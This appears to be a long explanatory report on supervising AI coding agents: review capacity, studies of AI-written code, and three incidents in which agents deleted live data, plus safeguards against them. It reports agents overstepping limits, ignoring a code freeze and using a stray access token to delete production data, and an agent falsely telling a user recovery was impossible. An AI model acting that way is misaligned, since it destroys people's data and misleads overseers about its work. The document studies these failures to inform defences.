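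Most mistakes in this kind of work are reversible. A model classified only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions as irreversible. The agents were built by Anthropic's customers, and about half of the actions were in software engineering. This supports letting agents do most of their work without interruption. But 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions, and a person who only watches may see them too late to stop them.

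### An agent that learns when to check in

Developers differ in how much contact they want with an agent, and the same developer may want more when it works on payments than on page colours. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 programmers who use coding agents, most of them very experienced. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21), followed by losing their understanding of the code (12 of 21).

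Shukla and colleagues then built Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in. The developer can set firm rules, such as never changing the live system's files, and the software around the model enforces them. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action from 0 to 1, using 13 features that include the size of the change, its effect on security and how the developer responded to similar actions before. If the score is above 0.90, Hedwig goes ahead. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead but lists the action for her to review afterwards. Below 0.20, it stops and asks. Her decisions adjust the scoring, so if she keeps refusing changes to the payment code, Hedwig will ask about them more often. She can also revoke its autonomy in one area without resetting the rest.

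The researchers tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 file changes. They trained it on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, and compared it with Claude Code, which had the same preferences in an instruction file. Another model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none.

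This shows only that the mechanism works. Each condition ran once, the developers were imaginary, and nobody has tested whether real people make better decisions with Hedwig. Its main weakness may be that it learns from careless approvals. If a developer approves forty commands without reading them, Hedwig could treat this as trust and stop asking about similar ones. It does record how carefully she reviews changes, which may help. A safer design would learn mainly from her corrections and refusals, because these show that she was paying attention. It would also never let a run of quick approvals remove the check on an action she can't undo.

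## Can code review keep up with the code that agents write?

The programmers in Shukla and colleagues' survey worried most about subtle bugs that get past code review. When an agent works in the background, review may be the only time a person looks at its code before customers use it.

Code review helps find defects, but it also spreads knowledge of the code and shares responsibility for changes. Suppose a pull request lets the online shop's customers change their delivery address after paying. The colleague who reviews it notices that someone could pay for local delivery and then switch to an address abroad. He also learns where the shop stores addresses, which will help if something breaks while the developer is on holiday. When he approves the change, he accepts some responsibility for it.

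Code review used to keep pace without much planning because, as Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review*, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. The team also learned how its system worked along the way. Now an agent can write a thousand lines in the time it takes to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

### What thirty hours of review can cover

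Suppose the shop's team handles 40 pull requests a week and spends 45 minutes reviewing each one, or 30 hours in total. If the team produces 80 a week with agents and still has 30 hours for review, each pull request gets 22.5 minutes.

Reviewers could insist on 45 minutes per change, but they would then finish only 40 changes a week, and 200 would be waiting after five weeks. They could also review half of the changes properly and merge the rest unread. Spending 60 hours a week on review would cover every change, but few developers want that job. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, or just under 3 hours of a 40-hour week. At that rate, 30 hours of review a week would take about 11 people, and 60 hours would take about 21.

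Pull requests are also getting longer. Houck reports that at Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the lines per change rose 106%. Together, these increases would mean that each developer produces about three times as many lines to review (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers said line-by-line review can't keep up.

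### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits on use. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

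The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time in early 2026, so the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI.

Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

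| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human effort increased even though reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. Reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the 310. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

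Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. According to He and colleagues, these results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The automated reviewers may have caught the obvious faults, or the human reviews that were no longer done may not have been catching many.

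Other companies seem to have let changes wait. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026), apparently describing the same study, reports that review time rose 49% at firms using coding agents, while the amount of code rose by up to 30%. Reviewers' formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a base of 13%.

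Skipped reviews may also be concentrated among a few people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors account for it.

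### Much more code, slightly more software

Merging a pull request doesn't put anything in front of customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code gets that far. They combined public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. These are the combined effects of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

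| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to steps that still need people, such as review and release. In their model, AI output and human work are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one step and equal weights, this gives:

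output = ((code⁻³ + human work⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Code and human work both start at 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Increasing the code tenfold raises output by 26%, and adding even more code raises it no further.

The number of releases may understate the gain, because a team that releases every Friday would show no increase even if each release contained twice as many changes. But the researchers also found that new apps became more common in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, while total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Either way, some of the code now waiting for review may not be worth writing, and asking for fewer changes is the easiest way to shorten the queue.

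### What a count of reverts misses

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the company study's researchers, found a less encouraging result in open-source projects. It compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by about 42%, and both stayed high.

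Much of this came from having more code, but complexity was still about 9% higher with Cursor after the researchers accounted for size. Projects with more warnings and greater complexity also added less code later. This effect was too small to explain the whole slowdown, so the researchers suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, got frustrated and used it less.

The findings are compatible because they concern different things. A change is reverted only when someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Complicated code that works doesn't prompt any of this. Suppose an agent correctly adds six special cases to the shop's delivery prices. Nobody will revert the change, but next year a developer may need a day to alter the prices instead of an hour. The company could therefore double its pull requests without an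 increase in reverts and still accumulate the kind of complexity that the Cursor study found. Releases could also lag behind in both cases.

The settings differed too. The company used newer models and paid for heavy use, and its gains were clear only in repositories created since 2022. The projects in the Cursor study used tools that are now old, and half had three contributors or fewer. The study's 42% is therefore a poor estimate of what today's agents do to a codebase, though it is still a reason for teams to track complexity as well as reverts.

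### What reviewers do when they know AI wrote the code

At the company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They did not go through more rounds of revision than the others. An experiment suggests that the label itself can slow people down.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers had added some faults. They labelled some passages as the work of an invented tool called CodeForgeAI and included a prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Each passage carried the label for only some of the participants.

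Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had the label. The difference was about 5 seconds on top of 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as the same thoroughness. Several participants had said they read AI-written code more carefully.

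That interpretation may be too harsh, since people may also look at a line for longer because they are reading it carefully. The researchers cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. They didn't measure how many of the added faults their participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful. But it suggests that part of the 20% delay at the company could come from suspicion of AI, regardless of the code's quality.

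Checking can also wear people out. In an experiment by Guangrui Fan and colleagues, summarised in the CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, 60 people did Python tasks with and without AI help. The same model provided all the help, as inline suggestions, a chat or structured prompts. With AI, people worked faster, made fewer mistakes and had a lower workload. The researchers also tracked "verification load" through signs of checking and repair, such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switching back and forth. This load explained part of the rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

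These participants spent a single session checking code they had just asked for, so reviewing a colleague's pull requests might affect people differently. If it is similarly tiring, the shop's 30 hours won't all be equally useful, because the tenth pull request of the day will get a worse review than the first.

### Making each change easier to check

Smaller pull requests are the most familiar remedy. If a 600-line change is split into six, the reviewer still has 600 lines to read but can understand one part at a time, and the team can undo one part without losing the rest. AI seems to be making pull requests larger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers can use a rule file to instruct an agent to keep changes small, but a reviewer who sees only one part may miss a fault in how the parts fit together.

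A test can give the reviewer something shorter to judge than the code. For the address change, it might check that a customer who pays 5 dollars for local delivery and then enters a foreign address must pay the difference. The colleague can tell in seconds whether that is what the shop wants. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who used tests to judge AI-written code reported significantly less mental load. The paper suggests that the tests gave them something concrete to reason about and left them with fewer suggestions to evaluate.

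But passing tests mean little if the agent misunderstood the request and wrote tests to match. The reviewer should read the tests as claims about what the software ought to do, and look for cases they leave out. The original request helps here. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review. Some moved back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched, while others used the prompt to understand what the code was for.

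Another idea is to show the reviewer a picture of the project. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding tool that draws a project as a map of about eight parts, named for what they do. Arrows between them carry short labels such as "feeds into". Parts blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted after it changes them. If a change to the shop was supposed to affect only addresses, a highlighted "Payments" box would alert the reviewer that the agent had changed that part too.

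In a trial, 16 developers completed three tasks, half of them with the map and half with only a chat. The two groups scored about the same on understanding the project, but those with the map understood more about how its parts were related and worked at a steadier pace. They also reported higher mental demand, lower effort and less trust in the agent. Less trust could be a benefit if it led people to check more, but the trial was too small to tell. A model draws the map, so the map may also leave out an important connection. The developers were directing the agent themselves, so Chou and colleagues haven't shown that the map would help a teammate who is new to the change.

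### Deciding what people should read

The shop could also spend less time reviewing routine pull requests and more on the rest. Suppose 50 of the 80 weekly pull requests are routine, such as changes to wording or page colours, and get 6 minutes each, or 5 hours in total. The other 30 can then get 50 minutes each, which is more than each pull request got before the shop started using agents.

This works only if the team sorts changes correctly, and the size of a change is a poor guide. Changing one line in the function that rounds prices affects every order. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, recommends sorting by what could fail and how far the damage could spread, no matter who wrote the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Gill would send changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer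 who owns that area. A team can automate much of this by listing the files that always need a named reviewer.

Many teams don't seem to have such rules. Kerner reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. In the survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look, and only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could reach. Developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand, according to 82% of respondents, but 58% said they understand what the code is meant to do but not every detail. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and sells a product meant to address these problems, so the figures are best treated as rough.

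He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. The shop could also give 5 of the 50 routine changes, picked at random, a full review each week to learn how often its sorting is wrong. At 45 minutes each, these reviews would take 3 hours and 45 minutes, which would still leave more than 40 minutes for each of the riskier changes.

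### Should agents review agents' code?

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code the same agents wrote. A vendor of independent AI review has an interest in that result, since it can be used to sell a separate reviewer. The study by He and colleagues can't confirm it, because their figure for automated review covers a single company and counts any AI reviewer, not just the agent that wrote the code.

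The main argument for AI review is capacity. An AI reviewer can read every line of every pull request within minutes, and it doesn't get tired. It can also compare a change with parts of the project that the human reviewer has never opened. It could easily find more than a person who skims the diff and approves it without comment. Osmani has agents sort batches of incoming pull requests before he looks at them, which leaves him more time for the ones that need thought.

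The strongest objection to AI review is that the reviewer may repeat the mistakes of the agent that wrote the code. Suppose agents write 100 faulty changes and the tests catch 60. If a reviewer catches 60% of the remaining 40, 84 are caught in total. But a reviewer that runs on the same model and has the same misleading request may accept the same wrong assumption. For example, an agent that assumes foreign addresses carry no extra charge will probably approve code that adds none. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the remaining 40, the total falls to 68. The industry analyst Paul Nashawaty told Kerner that AI can help with review, but that the agent that wrote the code shouldn't be its final validator. A different model should help, as should a fresh session that has the request but not the first agent's reasoning, though neither can supply facts that only people at the shop know.

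AI reviewers also create work. Suppose one leaves five comments on each of the shop's 80 pull requests. If a person takes 2 minutes to check each comment, checking them all takes more than 13 hours, nearly half of the team's review time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The study found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code.

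AI explanations have a similar drawback. In the same study, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Yet *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with reading code increased people's measured mental load, regardless of code size or experience, though they didn't report feeling it. The researchers argue that the reader now has to understand the code and also compare the AI's explanation with that understanding.

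Even a perfect AI reviewer would serve only one purpose of review. It could find the fault in the delivery price, but the colleague wouldn't learn where the shop stores addresses, and someone at the shop would still have to answer for the change. So it makes sense to have agents check every change for faults, and to have people read the risky ones and enough of the others to keep understanding the system.

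Before relying on an AI reviewer, a team can test it on past changes. The team could collect 50 changes that turned out to be faulty and 50 that caused no trouble, then run the AI reviewer on all of them without revealing which is which. A tool that flags 40 of the faulty changes and 5 of the good ones is worth having, but one that flags 45 of each will mostly waste human reviewers' time.

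## What has gone wrong when agents acted without a person watching?

Code review comes too late to stop damage an agent does while it is still working. In three well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted part of a live system and people had to repair it.

Three properties help explain what was missing each time. An agent's work is bounded if the agent can't reach systems it doesn't need to change. The work is observable if someone can see a mistake in time to act on it, and reversible if the team can undo the result. In more than half of the answers Wu and colleagues received about granting agents more autonomy, respondents asked for these properties.

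### A code freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs apps from plain-language requests. He had asked for a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts. After nine days he told the agent to "freeze" the code, and when he later returned, the records were gone, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

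According to SaaStr's own account, the app had a single database for both testing and live use, and the agent could change it. When some queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes, but nothing in Replit enforced this freeze.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

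The Stack was unsympathetic, pointing out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback and that "production" overstated the status of a hastily built trial project. Reading the guide would have spared Lemkin some worry, but it wouldn't have prevented the deletion. Replit also advertised to people with no coding skills, who were unlikely to know to ask whether their test and live data shared a database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that NDTV quotes, and promised Lemkin a refund.

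Within days, Replit began separating test databases from live ones. It also announced a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss an app without changing it. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### An outage that Amazon blamed on permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times.

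Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company's AI tools receive the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers also went ahead without a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

Amazon blames "user error", a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon denies that the earlier event affected AWS. Neither the company nor the newspaper describes how staff noticed the December problem or restored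 the system. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's online shop had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. An internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the causes of a longer run of incidents, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says only one incident involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer did stand between the agent and the live system, but needed a way to check the advice, which an approval button wouldn't have provided.

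### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, its test copy of the system. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live database. The volume was at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, and the agent deleted it using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

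The founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups from view along with the data. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

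Crane blames Cursor and Railway. The agent ran a destructive command despite his project's rules and Cursor's own instructions against doing so. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and he says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete live data.

Railway accepts part of this in its reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The company offered narrower tokens, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious, and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind. Deletions on Railway's website already had a 48-hour waiting period, but those requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions requested by programs and to the deletion of backups.

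The Daily WTF, a site about software mishaps, also blames PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it, not reading the documentation on backups, and relying on one provider for both its data and its recent backups. But it supports one of Crane's complaints. Even Railway's narrowest token can do anything within its environment, so a token for managing live web addresses could still have deleted live data.

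Crane also asked the agent to explain its actions, and he treats the list of broken rules it gave as a confession. The Daily WTF objects that a model can produce such a list just because the rules are in its input. This is a good objection, and it matters in practice because Replit's agent gave a false account of what Lemkin could recover. The hosting company is a better source than the agent on what can be restored.

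### Was the tool or its permissions at fault?

All three incidents required both excessive permissions and poor judgment by the agent. An agent without permission to delete a live system can't do so, however poor its judgment. But most engineers who accidentally had too much access wouldn't delete a live environment to fix a small fault, so Amazon's description of the AI's involvement as a "coincidence" seems too generous.

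Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. That could be true, but these incidents can't show whether it is, because they became known only through the damage they caused and nobody has counted the similar tasks that went well.

Abdelwahab gives a reason to treat agents differently from people even if agents make no more mistakes. A person knows that staging and production mean different things, even when the hosting company's software handles them the same way, and usually stops to get help after a mistake. An agent may misunderstand the difference and keep going, so it makes sense to give it less access than the person it works for. A software team can also fix permissions itself, but it has to wait for someone else to improve the model.

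| Incident | Bounded? | Observable in time? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No. The agent could change the only database. | No. Lemkin found the loss when he returned. | Yes, although the agent said otherwise. |
| Kiro | No. The engineer's access was too broad. | Unclear, but nobody else had to approve the change. | Eventually, after a 13-hour interruption. |
| PocketOS | No. A token in the agent's reach worked on live data. | No. The deletion took nine seconds. | Yes, but only by Railway, and days later. |

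### Keeping an agent away from live systems

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to clear out expired discount codes overnight. The agent can write and test its deletion script in a sandbox with a database of invented codes, where a mistake does no harm. But someone has to keep the test data realistic, and some faults appear only with live data. For example, the test database may contain no codes that have expired in one country but are still valid in another.

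Replit now applies a more specific version of the same idea by giving each published app a separate live database that its agent can't modify. The agent can usually read a copy that Replit keeps up to date when it needs to investigate a problem. It can also change the structure of the test database, for instance by removing a column, and Replit applies those changes to the live database when the user publishes the app. Before applying them, Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user try the app on a copy with the changes applied, and waits for approval.

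That approval is much easier to give carefully than the fortieth request to run a command, because it comes rarely and the user can see the effect first. A careless click could still lose data. The separation also means paying Replit for the live database's storage and computing time, and publishing a change may take the app offline briefly. Because the agent can read live data, this arrangement protects customers' records from deletion but not from exposure.

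PocketOS had a separate staging environment too, but its token worked outside staging. Isolation therefore depends on narrow credentials. Like the payment agent, the discount-code agent needs its own account, with permission only to read discount codes and mark them as expired. Credentials that stop working after an hour are safer still, because a forgotten copy soon becomes useless. The shop will have more accounts to manage, perhaps twenty for twenty agents with different tasks, and some jobs will fail overnight because nobody foresaw that the agent would need a particular file.

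Protected branches do the same for code. A protected branch is a line of work, usually the shared version, that the repository's host lets people change only under certain conditions, such as after a pull request is approved. A team can also lock a branch completely, which would have enforced Lemkin's freeze on code changes if Replit had offered it. These restrictions cause delays, especially when a fault needs fixing at night and the only person who can approve the fix is asleep. A protected branch also wouldn't have prevented any of these three deletions, because none of them went through a pull request.

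### Noticing a mistake in time to stop it

A log shows the steps that a diff leaves out, and *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) proposes turning such logs into a graph that reviewers can follow. But a log only helps during the night if it triggers an alert. The shop's database could alert the engineer on duty if more than 1% of the discount codes disappear within a minute. Every legitimate clear-out would also set off the alert unless someone remembered to announce it, and engineers who get too many false alarms stop taking them seriously.

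An alert wouldn't have saved PocketOS, because the action took nine seconds and nobody can react that quickly. An action that fast has to be paused for approval before it runs. Railway's website does this by listing changes to a customer's systems and applying none until the customer confirms. The drawback is that the work has to wait until someone is there to read the list.

Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't give, such as a reply to a text message, before any destructive action. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud providers treat a valid credential as enough proof that the customer intended the action. Such a rule would also halt ordinary scripts that delete old files every night. Railway's 48-hour delay seems a better compromise, since those scripts keep working and people still get time to object.

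Longer jobs can be split into batches so that they can be stopped midway. Suppose the shop has 20,000 expired codes. If the agent removes them all at once, a wrong date in its script could affect every code before anyone notices. If it removes 500 at a time and an automatic check runs after each batch, a fault that the check recognises affects at most 500 codes. If each check takes one minute, the 40 checks add 40 minutes, which hardly matters overnight.

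The company also needs to be able to cut off the agent's account, because typing "stop" into a chat relies on the model to comply. But stopping an agent at the wrong moment can make things worse. If someone had halted Kiro between deleting the environment and recreating it, customers would have had nothing to use. A safer order is to build the new environment, check that it works, switch customers over and only then remove the old one, although the company has to pay for both in the meantime.

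### Undoing the damage

Backups protect against an agent only if the agent can't delete them. PocketOS's ordinary backups became unavailable when the agent deleted the volume, and the company recovered its data from a separate set that Railway keeps at another site in case of fires and hardware failures. The shop could get similar protection by copying its data every night to a second provider and keeping that provider's password away from its agents and main systems.

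How much a backup helps depends on how recent it is. If the shop takes 500 orders a day, restoring last night's copy loses up to 500 orders. Restoring a three-month-old copy, like the one PocketOS had, would lose about 45,000. Some services can return a database to a chosen moment, which reduces the loss to almost nothing if the team knows when things went wrong. Replit's Core plan allows this for the past seven days, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. But restoring the whole database to Friday evening also removes Saturday's genuine orders, which someone then has to put back.

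Backups cost storage and, more importantly, practice. A team that has never restored one may discover in an emergency that the copies are incomplete.

Delayed deletion is simpler, because nobody has to restore anything. The system hides the data at once and erases it only when the waiting period ends. It works only if someone notices the deletion before then. Railway's 48 hours would have been plenty for PocketOS, which noticed within minutes. But if an agent deletes a database at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody uses it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours pass before anyone is likely to notice. Replit allows seven days when a user removes a live database, which covers a weekend but not a two-week holiday. A longer delay takes more storage and can conflict with a promise to erase a customer's personal data promptly.

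Recovering from an agent's mistake does not undo what happened in the meantime. Railway recovered the bookings, but the rental firms had already spent Saturday without them. Being able to reverse damage is therefore a weaker protection than keeping the agent away from the live system, though it also helps against human mistakes and broken hardware.

### Why a team of agents can miss what one would catch

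Each of these incidents involved a single agent. When several agents share a project, a fault can also go unnoticed because each agent treats it as another's job. Suppose one of the shop's agents writes the script that deletes old codes, another writes the backup and a third writes the restore button. Each part passes its own tests, but nobody checks whether the button can restore a deleted code.

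Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this happens by giving the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the test with five models, typically about 30 times for each arrangement.

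In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to 1,000 dollars or less. The researchers had made sure that this was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people:

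(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = 1,445 dollars per patient

An agent that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 people and so catch at most half of the cases, so the agents had to choose between exceeding the budget and letting people die.

Teams of agents chose worse than single agents, by a margin that varied widely with the model and the task. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers who test a single agent, or a group of agents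 on one task, therefore can't assume that the result will hold for a group or for another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group each do less to prevent harm than they would alone. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it would miss patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but a statistical adjustment can't prove that the missing tests caused the bad programs. The same behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

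Having agents review each other's code didn't reliably work, with or without instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with a few models. Combining two measures worked best. The manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for checking the whole program and authorized to change any part of it. Together, these measures brought teams close to the single agent's level in nearly every case. Appointing a lead without the document worked less consistently, and the document alone helped only modestly.

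The tests used only Claude models, and the goals conflicted by design, so the gaps may be smaller in everyday programming. Still, the remedy is easy enough for the shop to try. It could tell one agent to delete a code, restore it and check that a customer can use it again, and let that agent fix whichever part fails.

Letting an agent change every file is compatible with the advice about narrow permissions if its authority covers only the project's code. In the experiment, the safety lead worked in a shared folder, and no patients depended on its work. The shop's lead agent should likewise be able to rewrite any part of the discount system in the test environment, but have no credential that works on the live system.

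## How does the developer's job change?

A team of agents needs a person to set its requirements, decide what each agent may change and judge the finished program. That person is usually a developer, and at some companies this work has largely replaced typing code. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic makes the tool and has a strong incentive to use it heavily, so the share is probably much lower at other companies. The developers in JetBrains' survey estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of their code. Anthropic's figure also doesn't measure how much people decided about the code.

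### Five kinds of working day

Suppose the online shop starts selling gift cards. A customer can spend part of a card now and the rest later. If he returns something he bought with a card, the refund has to go back onto the card, because otherwise people could turn gift cards into cash.

With standalone chat, the developer asks for code and copies it into the project. She has to find the right place for it herself, so she learns where gift cards affect the payment code.

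With inline suggestions, she accepts and edits. She is still programming, but she keeps switching between writing code and judging it.

In an AI-first workspace, she directs. Most of what she writes is now English, such as a description of how gift cards should work.

A developer working with an API integration builds and maintains prompts and checks. She produces a script that will handle many later tasks, so if its output gets worse after a model update, she has to find out why.

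On an agentic platform, a developer may supervise three agents at once, one each for the gift-card page, refunds and emails. She writes the task descriptions and moves between the results as they arrive. Her most useful contribution might be noticing that the refund and email agents made different assumptions about expired cards.

### How seventeen developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they do before, during and after an agent works. All used agents at least weekly, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more.

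The developers began overseeing the agent before the first prompt. Some wrote detailed standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete, while others had never changed the default settings. The developers then planned the work with the agent and split it into small parts that they could test separately. When the agent kept failing to do what he wanted, one developer wrote the crucial lines himself and let it do the rest. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because such small tasks finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the result.

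Review was hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent quite a while working out the code first. When an agent corrected a mistake, developers also felt they had to read everything again, because it might have changed something else. They coped by taking shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
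- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
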